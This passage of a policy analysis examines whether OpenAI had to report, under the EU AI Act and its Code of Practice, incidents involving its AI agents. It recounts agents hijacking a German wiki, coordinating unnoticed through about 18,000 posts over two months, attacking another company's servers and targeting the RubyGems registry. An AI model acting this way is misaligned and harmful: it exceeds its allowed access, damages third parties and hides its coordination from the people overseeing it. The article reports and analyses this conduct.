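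#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The Article 55 duty to report serious incidents was already binding in July, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. Whether the duty covered this incident depends on the models and the harm involved.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, so the company could argue that the exemption applied.

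There are three replies to this. The small-business association DIGITAL SME says that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for at least one of the models involved. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a live attack on another company's servers took place in such conditions, even if OpenAI never intended it.

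The reply based on GPT-5.6 Sol is the most convincing because it doesn't require a broad reading of the Act, but it depends on luck. If the unreleased model had escaped alone, the damage could have been just as great, and OpenAI would have had a much better case for the exemption.

The Act may not cover cybersecurity breaches as a harm, but the Code does, and OpenAI has signed it. If OpenAI first learned of its models' role from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the Code's five-day deadline required it to report by 21 July, the day it went public about the incident. Herbosch's view that the incident was reportable therefore seems right, at least when a signatory's released model is involved, though no court has considered the point.

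Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers remain divided over the wider question. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say now how it interprets the exemption. He said that deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act will need updating if the exemption is as broad as some fear. He believes the danger begins as soon as the technology exists, even before a company releases it.

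#### What the Commission knew

Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. 高 reports that Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, according to Foo. They told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew, and that more information would follow. If that is correct, the Commission knew of OpenAI's role before 21 July, and Benifei was wrong on this point unless he meant Parliament or the public. The officials did not say how far in advance OpenAI had informed the Commission or how much it had disclosed.

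Benifei's broader complaint is better supported. Even on the officials' account, the Commission knew only what the companies chose to tell it, and the AI Office later judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The AI Office could not have compelled the companies to disclose more in July, because its powers began on 2 August.

#### Incidents that the company did not notice or report

Outside researchers brought to light two other OpenAI incidents, which show a weakness that better enforcement powers would not fix. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and left each other about 18,000 posts over two months. In May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

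Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had reported it but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from later in September, says OpenAI did not. The first account is probably right because it is more specific and names the official who confirmed the report. The date of the report matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

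The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report of the RubyGems incident, though it knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible when nobody can show damage, and the Code doesn't require a separate report for a near miss. But agents that coordinate unnoticed for two months are strong evidence about the risk of losing control, even if they cause no damage. The AI Office can ask about such cases under Article 91 without proving that the company had to report them, provided someone has alerted it to them.
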